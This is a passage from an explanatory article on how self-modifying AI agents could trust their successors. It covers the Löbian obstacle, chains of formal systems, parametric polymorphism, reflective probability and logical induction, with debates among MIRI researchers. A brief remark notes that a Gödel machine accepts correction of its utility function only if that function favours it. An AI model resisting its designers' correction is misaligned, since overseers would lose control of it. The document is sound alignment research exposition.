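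Verifiers mostly reason about what a particular program does, as in the proof about `divide`. Fallenstein didn't see how this could extend to a program that creates another program, which creates a third, which goes out into the world and looks for the most efficient way to use any transistors it finds. In an even more remote example, a descendant has whole solar systems of computing power, and the programmers want to know that it won't run simulations that happen to contain suffering beings. Fallenstein thought that for this, the proof would have to show that each program will reason correctly about the next.

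Some restricted schemes still work for the whole chain. If all million changes pass through one checker that no AI in the chain can alter, and each new program provably meets the same specification, a short induction shows that every program meets it. AI 1 then doesn't have to trust AI 2's judgement. Fallenstein's argument applies when successors may replace the checker or build machines that it doesn't check. It also applies when the specification concerns the world, because a smarter successor may then be right about what is safe for reasons that the old checker can't evaluate. The cake-making robot faced a small version of this problem when it had to judge a veto module that could predict bouncing spoons.

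### Reasoning about a smarter system

Designers need general arguments about a successor more intelligent than they are because they cannot predict each of its actions and check it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why with the example of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so its programmers, who were much weaker players, could not have predicted them. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who made a similar point about writing characters cleverer than their author.

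The programmers nevertheless had good reason to expect Deep Blue to play well. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, and could conclude, according to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, that its search was aimed effectively at winning. As they made the program stronger, they could be more confident that it would win, but they were less able to predict its next move. This kind of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor is called Vingean reflection.

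In formal models, the successor's actions may appear only inside statements about all of its actions. A proof may not list what the successor will do, but it may establish that

for every observation o′: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)),

where π′(o′) is whatever the successor does after observing o′, f′(o′) is its default action and EU′ is expected utility at that point. Fallenstein and Soares use this statement to justify a rewrite. Suppose the old default is worth 0.5, and the successor would achieve 0.6 on average if it always took its own default action. If the statement holds, the successor achieves at least 0.6, and the rewrite beats the old default. The agent can reach this conclusion without knowing a single one of the successor's actions.

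A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. That is true if time doesn't matter. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions per second, and a person who took one second for each would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its thinking. An AI deciding whether to build a successor that thinks faster than it does would also be too slow to predict the successor's actions by reproducing its calculations.

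Arbital limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. If a successor just replaces repeated subtraction with long division, its answers are entirely predictable. Many rewrites of ordinary code are like this and do not need Vingean reflection, which becomes necessary when the successor is supposed to make better choices than its predecessor would have.

### Steinhardt's demand for a concrete case

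Steinhardt found the case for this line of research very abstract and wasn't persuaded by it. He thought it implausible that human reasoning would run into the obstacle that worried MIRI. He thought such a claim needed concrete examples, and MIRI hadn't produced any. The examples he could think of, from his own work in AI and verification and his colleagues' work on program analysis, all counted against it.

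Fallenstein could offer toy models in which an AI with an exact logical description of its environment fails to approve rewrites that it obviously should approve. Fallenstein admitted having no example of a real-world general AI with this problem, but only because nobody could write down any general AI that works in the real world. The link to practice was the conjecture that an AI needing very high confidence in its rewrites will use something much like formal proofs. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning escapes the obstacle, but thought it couldn't provide that level of confidence. Steinhardt left most of the technical points for a conversation with Christiano a few days later.

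Another commenter questioned the link directly, arguing that an agent can run a proposed successor in simulation and see what it does, without having to prove anything about the successor's reasoning. MIRI later conceded part of the point in *New report* (2015), a summary of a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, which says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The paper defends proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about successors. It rejects the usual model, an agent that maximises expected utility, because that model doesn't reflect that a less intelligent agent can't predict a smarter one in detail.

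Self-modifying systems now exist, which makes Steinhardt's demand easier to assess than it was in 2013. The Darwin and Red Queen Gödel Machines accept changes based on test scores, so they don't need to prove that their successors reason soundly. This supports Steinhardt's view that a system can improve itself without encountering the problem. It is weak evidence against Fallenstein, who was concerned with reaching enough confidence to allow an enormous number of unsupervised changes, which test scores don't provide.

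Amin's tower comes closer to a concrete case. When someone proposes to change a gate, the gate above can't examine every change the new gate will ever admit, because nobody has proposed those changes yet, so it has to rely on a general argument about all of them. Amin lists the logic of such repeated self-reference among the open questions. However, the tower is a research prototype, and the level above judges each gate, so no gate has to certify itself.

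### What the designer has to follow

The two options differ in what the designer has to understand.

| | Checkable formalism | General proof |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A limited property, such as never running out of charge | Everything she wants, as one utility function |
| Axioms | The program and a simple model of what it controls | The hardware, the initial program and the environment |
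| What judges later changes | The same checker every time | Whatever the last rewrite put in its place |
| What she can foresee | Every accepted change has the property | Every accepted change raises expected utility, if the axioms are true |

A general proof requires less of the designer as the system grows. She can follow the argument about a million successors without reading any of their code, and the system can use methods that no human-written checker would have recognised as safe. But she has to get much more right at the start. If she leaves something out of the warehouse robot's specification, she can correct it before the next change, whereas a Gödel machine will let her correct its utility function only if that function already gives it a reason to.

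She also learns less about the changes themselves. When the warehouse robot's checker accepts a program, she can read in four rows why the battery will never run flat. A target theorem shows that a change raises expected utility over the machine's whole life, but the proof may be far too long for her to read. She might not know whether the next rewrite will speed up a subroutine, build new hardware or remove the proof searcher.

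Her confidence then rests on the claim that whatever the formal system proves is true. She can accept this about a standard system such as ZFC without a formal proof, for the same reasons mathematicians do. But if AI 1 acts only on formal proofs, it has to prove from its own axioms that AI 2's proofs can be trusted.

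## Why a system cannot simply prove its own reasoning sound

If AI 2 uses the same formal system T as AI 1, then AI 1 has to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible for any consistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T contains a proof of the statement φ". A computer can store any proof as a number, so □φ is itself a statement about numbers, and T can express it. The sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" becomes □φ → φ. Löb's theorem is:

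If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

This is surprising because □φ → φ seems like such a weak claim. A mathematician who relies on ZFC will readily agree that if ZFC proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true, even if she doesn't know whether a proof exists. But ZFC can't prove this implication unless it also proves Goldbach's conjecture. When T does prove φ, □φ → φ follows trivially. So T can prove that its proofs are reliable only for statements it proves anyway.

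Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency in this form, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This proves that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

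A consistent formal system escapes the puzzle because it can't define truth for all its own sentences. It can define provability, though. With the quine trick, one can construct a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

The proof also needs three facts about provability. If T proves a statement A, then T proves □A, because it can check the proof. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because one can join two proofs together. And T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated inside T. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

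1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because line 6 is what L claims.
8. □L, because T has just proved L.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The assumption enters only at line 6. Without it, the argument stops at the harmless conclusion that if L is provable, so is φ.

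### A robot that cannot approve its own upgrade

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky presented for discussion in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They were looking for agent designs that tile. An agent with such a design approves successors of the same design, so its properties, including its goals, persist through a chain of rewrites.

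Take the cake-making robot again, with the red button that kills a puppy. This time it has no separate veto module. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of Safe(b), the statement that b does not lead to a press of the button. It is considering a successor with the same rule and the same formal system but a much faster way of finding proofs. The robot would have to reason as follows:

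1. Building the successor is safe if every action the successor takes is safe.
2. According to its code, the successor takes an action b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in T. So □Safe(b) holds for every action it takes.
3. If T proves an action safe, then it is safe. In symbols, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe, and the robot may build it.

The robot can establish the second step by reading code. The third step runs into the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, T proves that step only for actions that T also proves safe. The robot doesn't know which actions its faster successor will find, so it needs the third step for every possible action. T would then have to prove every possible action safe, in which case nobody would need a safety rule.

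The problem is clearest when b is pressing the red button. The robot can prove in T that pressing it is not safe. A person who reads the successor's code can conclude that it won't press the button, because it would first need a proof that pressing is safe, and no such proof exists. To reach the same conclusion, the robot has to prove that no such proof exists. Since T already proves that pressing is not safe, a proof that it is safe would make T inconsistent. The robot would therefore have to prove T consistent, which it can't do, by Gödel's theorem. It rejects the upgrade because it can't rule out that the successor will press the button, even though the successor follows the same rule that has always stopped the robot from pressing it.

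The robot could make some changes if a rewrite only had to be no worse than keeping the old code. If the robot can prove that the old and new code choose the same action in every situation, the two are equally good, whether or not T's proofs can be trusted. Replacing bubble sort with merge sort passes this test as long as speed doesn't affect what the robot does. A better proof search fails because it is meant to find actions that the old robot would have missed.

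The derivation doesn't depend on what "safe" means. The robot would get stuck at the same step if "safe" meant "never lets the battery run flat" instead of "doesn't press the button". Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made this point about the whole problem of self-improving agents in an interview published in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019). He said the difficulty is to build an agent that reliably does something, whatever that something is, and continues to do it as it becomes more capable.

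### Why the robot cannot just assume it

If a formal system has, for every φ, an axiom stating that its own proofs of φ are correct, then by Löb's theorem it proves every φ. So although the designers believe that T is sound, they can't simply give the robot an axiom that its own system is sound. The robot would prove, for example, that every possible action is at least as good as its successor's default. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, it would then believe that its new default was the worst policy available.

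Another failure, called the procrastination paradox, needs no formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

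An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this argument, because it can't prove that its later self's argument will be correct. If its default is to press the button, it does so. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Lowering the standard of proof is just as risky. Suppose that, to allow proofs about proofs, the robot may take any acceptable action, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. T can then prove □Acceptable(b) → Acceptable(b) for every action b, because this follows from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, including pressing the red button.

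### A chain of weaker and weaker systems

Although a formal system can't prove itself sound, it can prove a weaker system sound. Let T0 be a standard system such as ZFC. T1 adds to T0, for every property φ, the axiom that φ(n) holds for every number n for which T0 proves φ(n). Actions can be numbered, so this covers Safe. T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each system's new axioms concern only proofs in the system below it.

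If the first robot uses T3, it can start a chain of three rewrites:

| Robot | Uses | Can approve a successor that uses | Rewrites left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T3 | T2 | 3 |
| Second | T2 | T1 | 2 |
| Third | T1 | T0 | 1 |
| Fourth | T0 | nothing in the chain | 0 |

The first robot proves that the second takes an action only if T2 proves it safe. The axioms of T3 imply that whatever T2 proves is true, so all the second robot's actions are safe. Building the third robot is one of these actions, so the first robot doesn't have to examine the third. The second robot approves the third in the same way, and the third approves the fourth. The fourth robot can't use this argument to approve any further upgrade, even a good one.

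A longer chain delays the end but does not prevent it. If the designers started with T1,000,000, the chain would allow a million rewrites. They could instead start with a system whose axioms state that every system in the infinite sequence T0, T1, T2, ... is sound. But the first successor would have to use one particular system from that sequence, such as T5,000, and the chain would then allow only 5,000 more rewrites.

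Each successor also has weaker mathematics than its predecessor, although it is supposed to be smarter. Suppose T0 is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The logician Reuben Goodstein studied a procedure that starts with a number written in terms of powers of 2, changes every 2 to a 3, and subtracts 1. It then writes the result in terms of powers of 3, changes every 3 to a 4, subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it also ends at 0. Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure ends for any particular starting number, but not that it ends for all of them, which T1 can prove. So a robot that uses T1 could approve a program because the procedure always ends, but its successor, using T0, couldn't follow the proof.

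That loss would rarely matter for a kitchen robot, but the limit on the number of rewrites would. Fallenstein and Soares, who use a chain of seven as their example, call the solution not particularly satisfactory. They add that you can show every system in the chain is consistent if you accept that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is a kind of infinity so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

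### A chain that never runs out

The chain could instead run the other way without end, with each robot's system having an axiom that whatever the next robot's system proves about safety is true. T0 would have this axiom about T1, T1 about T2, and so on. The obvious way of building this chain makes T0 inconsistent. If all the systems follow the same pattern, raising every index by one turns a proof in T0 into a proof in T1. T0 can prove this, so it can prove that T1 proves whatever T0 proves about safety. Combined with its axiom about T1, this lets T0 prove that its own conclusions about safety are true, and by Löb's theorem it is then inconsistent.

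Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the chain by attaching a condition to each link. System n certifies the next one only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than arithmetic. The robot can check any particular n by decoding it, so it can always approve the next successor. But the index-raising argument needs a proof that the condition holds for every n, and the systems are too weak to provide one.

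With this repair, T0 can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. Hardly any mathematician believes this. A robot using T0 could improve itself forever, but it would have a false belief about set theory (assuming ZF is consistent), and a designer would have to make sure that nothing important depended on that belief.

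Fallenstein later found an endless chain of systems that prove only true statements. Fallenstein and Soares explain that each system proves the next one sound only for statements of the form "for every time t, ψ(t)", where a computer can work out whether ψ(t) holds for any particular t. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" can serve as ψ(t) if the environment is computable. "The button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form, since no amount of waiting would refute it. The agent in the procrastination paradox relied on its successor's proof of such a statement, which an agent using this chain would have no reason to believe.

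Discounting lets the agent compare expected utilities over an endless future despite the restriction. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the first reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, all later rewards together add at most 1/1024. To show that a rewrite is at least as good as the default, the agent compares their running totals. It adds the maximum value of the later rewards to the rewrite's total and shows that the sum is never less than the default's total, wherever it stops counting each one. A computer can check the claim for any particular pair of stopping times, so the claim has the permitted form. Fallenstein and Soares only outline the proof that agents of this kind can approve rewrites indefinitely.

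### Safe for an unknown number of steps

In another construction from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, which they call parametric polymorphism, every robot in the chain uses the same formal system. It contains a symbol k that stands for some whole number, and the axioms give no information about which one. For every property φ it has the axiom:

If k > 0 and the system proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1).

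The robot's rule changes to match. It now takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for k steps, meaning that nothing presses the red button within the next k steps. In outline, it approves a successor with the same rule like this:

1. If k = 0, there are no steps to worry about, and building the successor is safe.
2. If k > 0, the first step consists of building the successor, which doesn't press the button.
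3. The successor then takes only actions that the system proves safe for k steps. By the axiom, these are safe for at least k − 1 steps.
4. One step plus k − 1 steps makes k steps, so building the successor is safe for k steps.

The axiom takes away one step, but one step has already passed when the successor acts, so the robot loses nothing. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because the system can't prove k > 0, so it can't prove unconditionally that its own proofs are sound.

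An outsider can see that the axiom is true for every value of k. If k = 0, it makes no claim. If everything the system proves is true when k = 5, then the axiom is true when k = 6, because it claims only that the proved statements hold with 5 in place of k. The same argument extends from any number to the next. So a designer can conclude that the robots are safe for any number of steps she chooses, although the robots can't conclude this.

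It isn't clear what k would mean to the robot, since no fact about its kitchen corresponds to it. The method also suits goals of avoiding something up to a deadline, but it has no obvious use for the goal of eventually finishing a cake. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* covers partly unknown but deterministic environments, according to its abstract, and offers what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a very crude extension to environments that involve chance.

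### From the blackboard to a theorem prover

In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method, called model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs in higher-order logic and checks them. This logic can make statements about all functions or all sets as well as all numbers. For a given statement φ, their tool produces a checked theorem that if φ is provable in higher-order logic, then φ is true.

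The tool gets around Löb's theorem by adding to higher-order logic the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This provides a collection of sets large enough to serve as a model of the logic. One can then prove that the logic's rules never lead from truth to falsehood in that model. The tool must also prove that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. For a chain of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. Mathematicians have long studied these assumptions without finding a contradiction, but nobody can derive them from the usual axioms.

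A theorem about φ is far from enough to build a robot that approves its successor. Kumar and his colleagues tried to narrow this gap using Botworld, a simulated world in which robots can build other robots. They wanted a checked theorem about an agent that goes through several steps of reasoning about itself. Creighton reports that this turned out to be a massive undertaking. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what the theorem and a prototype agent would require, but Kumar did not claim to have completed either. Another attempt might take much less work with language models that write checkable proofs.

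### What the obstacle does to the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine can be described in the same terms as these robots. Fallenstein and Soares model it as a suggester-verifier agent whose default is to remain one. The obstacle applies directly when it considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same axioms, because it can't prove that the new machine's proofs will be correct. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker axioms, but it would then run out of rewrites, like the robot that started with T3.

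The endless chains don't solve the machine's other problem, which is that it can't prove its axioms are free of an inconsistency that would make waiting the best choice. Trusting a successor's proofs gives the machine a lower limit on how well the successor will do, but it also needs an upper limit on how well it would do by waiting.

An exception is a rewrite that the machine can prove is the best possible. In Schmidhuber's example, the best policy is to press one lever forever, so no amount of luck could produce a better program. If waiting also wastes a moment in which the machine could have pressed the lever, it can prove that switching is strictly better. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also still holds, because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful, though the obstacle means there may be very few of these.

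### Whether the obstacle matters

A reader of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why a pocket calculator, which also changes its own internal state, never runs into Löb's theorem. A calculator doesn't have to judge its later calculations. The obstacle affects an agent only if it bases decisions on the quality of its own or its successor's future reasoning and requires proof of that quality. An agent whose rewrites all pass through a fixed checker avoids the obstacle because its designers, who are outside the system, are the ones who trust the checker. People avoid it too, because they make plans that depend on thinking sensibly tomorrow without requiring proof that they will.

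In the October 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI expected the obstacle to block any solution. Yudkowsky answered that it was "not a big obstacle to AI". He said it might have a very simple solution that nobody had thought of, or might never arise in the theory that people eventually used. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but had always thought he meant a minor obstacle, without realizing that he meant it might not be one at all. Yudkowsky was puzzled that he had so much trouble getting this across. He valued the obstacle because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and at the time he found it extremely hard to separate out any piece of the larger problem for them.

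Choosing a problem for its precision is risky because the precise problems may not be the important ones. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn a utility function that it doesn't start out with. Yudkowsky replied that he could name other unsolved problems, but none as crisp. In the post, he defends his choice with an analogy to chess. Someone who can explain how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is still far from building Deep Blue, but someone who can't even explain that is confused about the game and has no hope of building a real chess program. He admitted that he couldn't be certain the analogy held for self-modifying AI.

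The analogy is weakest where theory has to be put into practice. Deep Blue searched part of the tree of moves that a perfect player would search completely, so the ideal method guided the real one. Today's self-modifying systems mostly rely on test scores instead of searching for proofs about their successors, so the tiling results can contribute to them only through their general ideas.

One commenter on the post doubted that the work would contribute anything, because there were so many possible AI designs, perhaps ten billion, that work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. He thought a paper that modelled self-improving AI on the Chinese economy was about as likely to help. In bridge-building, he argued, one test showing that a material is too weak rules out countless designs, and he wanted to wait for similar evidence about AI. Yudkowsky found the objection baffling.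 He replied that ideas carry over from one design to another, and that he would also be interested in a proof that one economy could build another while keeping the prices of certain basic goods fixed. The procrastination paradox supports his reply, because it arises for any agent that trusts its later self too readily, with or without formal proofs. The commenter was right, however, that the first self-modifying systems would look very different from the paper's agents.

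Critics also wondered why people who verify programs professionally weren't worried. Fallenstein answered that ordinary verification never has to deal with a long chain of successors that haven't been written yet. At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt, who had asked for a concrete case, also disputed the broader claim that AI researchers recognised reasoning about oneself as an important problem.

Verification specialists do meet the obstacle when they verify their own tools. In 2006 John Harrison, who wrote the theorem prover HOL Light, used it to check the soundness of its own core. He couldn't prove the full logic consistent from its own axioms, so he used the full logic to prove a weakened version consistent, and he proved the full logic consistent in a system with an additional axiom. Each proof is a single link of the descending chain. One link is enough for Harrison because he wants to trust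 one proof checker, not a long series of successors. His colleagues' lack of concern is good evidence that the obstacle is easy to avoid in ordinary verification, but much weaker evidence about a system that approves its own successors without end.

Another commenter, a graduate student in machine learning, questioned whether an AI needs to prove its modifications safe and whether it could. He expected researchers to solve most of MIRI's problems as a side effect of more basic work on AI, though he thought it reasonable for MIRI to follow its own hunches. Yudkowsky again answered that small risks add up over a long series of changes. He suspected that the eventual solution would share some properties with logic even if it didn't use theorems. Whether the obstacle matters therefore depends on the earlier dispute over how many unsupervised changes an AI will make. With Christiano's few dozen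 supervised changes, a descending chain of a hundred systems would be long enough, even if every change required a proof.

Later work on tiling has mostly moved away from proofs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport write that the logical approach met serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem, and they study agents that maximise expected utility instead. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

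## Trusting a successor by probability instead of proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities can approve a successor without proving that all its actions are safe. It estimates how likely they are to be safe and compares the expected results. Suppose the cake-making robot values each cake at 1 and a press of the red button at −100,000. With its present code it expects to make 1,000 cakes and never press the button. A faster successor would make 1,500 cakes but has a probability p of pressing the button once. The robot should build the successor if

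1,500 − 100,000p > 1,000,

which means that p must be below 0.5%. Löb's theorem doesn't stop the robot from putting p at 0.1%. But the robot needs a reason for that number, and the number depends on how well a system it can't predict in detail will reason.

### Self-trust from a record

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital, Christiano argues that an agent can trust itself for the same reasons people do. People trust their own judgement to the extent that they have found it reliable, not because of an axiom. An agent should therefore treat its own judgements much as it treats the views of wise peers, as evidence that may be strong but that new considerations can overturn. For example, if a friend who is usually right about restaurants recommends one, you go there unless you see a health inspector's notice on the door. If you followed the rule "whatever my friend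 says is true", you would have to ignore the notice. An axiom of the form □φ → φ would likewise make an agent ignore evidence against its own judgements.

His test case is a sentence X: "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability." To make this easier to follow, let X be about the probability the agent assigns at noon. Suppose that probability is 49%, and the agent finds this out a minute later. The agent can now see that X is true, so it believes X. Its new confidence doesn't make X false, because X is only about noon. If the agent had to keep its noon probability, it would still assign 49% to a sentence it could see was true.

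Christiano compares this to learning "I assign Y a probability of 49%; also Y". Anyone who learned that would start believing Y, and nobody would call it a paradox. In the case of X, the exact value of the old belief is the new evidence. He concludes that Gödelian self-reference poses no special difficulty for an agent that trusts itself this way. He leaves open how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy and what exactly it then knows.

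One worry about this approach is that an AI's first standards of reasoning might become permanent. If the designers leave out a valid pattern of reasoning, the AI will treat it as an error and build successors that also reject it. Christiano doubts this, because an AI trying to predict well will provisionally accept whatever patterns lead to correct predictions. Suppose the designers forgot mathematical induction, which can be used to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The AI could check that 1 + 3 = 4, that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. After enough successes, it would accept induction at least as suggestive evidence, much as it would accept a law of physics. Christiano adds that people have also debated their rules of logic and developed them to fit the facts.

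This is a good answer for patterns of reasoning that improve predictions, but it doesn't help with a mistaken goal, because no failed prediction would correct it.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

To trust itself by probability, an agent needs consistent beliefs about its own beliefs, and it isn't obvious that it can have them. Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem shows that no consistent language can define truth for all its own sentences, because one could then write "this sentence is false". Probability runs into similar trouble if the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. Let X be the sentence "the agent's probability for X is below 50%". If the agent's probability for X is below 50%, the agent is certain of that and therefore certain of X, so its probability for X is 100%, which is a contradiction. If its probability is 50% or more, the agent is certain of that and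 therefore certain that X is false, so its probability for X is 0%, which is also a contradiction.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

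The P(φ) inside the brackets is the agent's own description of its probability. The agent is certain that this probability lies in any open interval that contains its actual value. If P(φ) is 0.7, the agent is certain that it lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but the principle doesn't make the agent certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

With this small retreat, X has a consistent probability. A value of 0.4 still fails, because the agent would be certain that its probability lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and so certain of X. A value of 0.6 fails for the mirror-image reason. But at exactly 0.5, every open interval around the value includes numbers on both sides of the threshold. The agent can't tell whether its probability is just below 0.5 or not, and it can give each possibility a probability of 50%. (A comment on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic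 Logic"* writes the condition as a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. That must be a slip, because with a = b = 0.5 the agent would be certain that its probability lies strictly between 0.5 and 0.5.)

In the October 2013 conversation transcribed by MIRI, Yudkowsky said Christiano interpreted the result to mean that the undefinability of truth is "an artifact of demanding infinite precision", an idea Yudkowsky found very intriguing. When Steinhardt asked for an example of what might get around the Löbian obstacle, Yudkowsky called Christiano's theory extremely representative, though he didn't know whether it was the answer.

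Philosophers of logic have tried other repairs. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* keeps a principle of introspection but states it with a truth predicate, so the principle applies when it is true that the agent assigns a certain probability to a sentence. The proposal builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which paradoxical sentences can be neither true nor false.

The reflection principle gives the agent accurate beliefs about what it believes, but not yet a reason to think those beliefs are right. According to Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the proof uses a fixed-point theorem to establish that suitable probabilities exist, without showing how to compute them. These probabilities also obey the ordinary laws of probability, under which every theorem has probability 1. An agent with such beliefs would already know the consequences of its axioms, so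 it would gain nothing from a successor that was merely quicker at proving theorems.

### What logical induction proves about self-trust

Real agents are uncertain about mathematics because they haven't had time to work it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them day by day. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Traders are efficient programs that look for mistakes in the prices. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents,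 a trader could keep making money by selling a share in every such statement.

The market can also price sentences about its own prices. For example, a share might pay $1 if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price were heading for 70 cents, the share would pay out, so traders would buy it and push the price up. If it were heading for 90 cents, they would sell. Over a long series of such shares, prices get so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. This solution is much like the reflection principle's, except that an algorithm computes it.

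Garrabrant and colleagues then prove that a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. One of their theorems is that its present probability for a statement approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why that isn't enough. Imagine an agent that puts φ at 50% and expects to be certain tomorrow, one way or the other, and wrong in either case. The average of its future probabilities is still 50%, but it obviously doesn't trust them. So there is a stronger theorem, which is roughly that

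P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

A logical inductor assigns φ a probability of at least 95%, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 95%, even if it now assigns φ a low probability.

The word "roughly" is needed because the exact version would be false. Let φ be "my later probability for φ will be below 50%". If the agent supposes that its later probability will be 50% or more, then φ is false under that supposition, and the agent should now give it a probability near zero. The theorem therefore blurs the condition slightly around the threshold. If the agent supposes that its later probability will be exactly 50%, it gives φ a very low probability. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives φ a probability of about 50%. This fits Christiano's picture of the wise peer, whose opinion is worth following unless you know something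 that opinion leaves out.

Logical inductors can also handle the case where the cake-making robot got stuck because it couldn't prove T consistent. Suppose the successor can write at most 10^20 symbols in its lifetime. The robot then only needs confidence that no proof of roughly that length derives a contradiction from T. A logical inductor whose axioms are those of T becomes almost certain of this in time, if T is in fact consistent. On day n, it can be almost certain even for proofs whose maximum length grows as fast as any computable function of n. It also learns to recognise inconsistent theories long before anyone could find the contradiction. However, it never becomes certain that T is consistent when there is no limit on proof length.

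These results fall well short of letting a robot approve its upgrade. The self-trust theorem is about the same algorithm after more days of thinking, so it doesn't cover a successor with different code. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and a logical inductor could have any beliefs for its first million days and still satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their bounds on how long the guarantees take to hold are poor, call the algorithm impractical, and note that it doesn't make decisions.

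### When an agent leaves its successor alone

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, deals with decisions. It defines an agent at one moment as trusting the agent at another if, given the chance, the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second. Tiling then means that earlier versions of the agent trust later ones. The paper presents its results as mathematical sketches.

Maximising expected utility isn't enough for tiling. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But an ordinary agent refuses once the coin has landed heads, because paying would then only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore like to rewrite itself into an agent that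 pays.

Demski and colleagues instead study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays the $10 without needing the rewrite. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its actions for all possible observations in a single calculation. If its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because it can directly choose any behaviour a rewrite would produce. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in advance and never has to trust a later decision. The calculation would also be too large for any powerful system to carry out.

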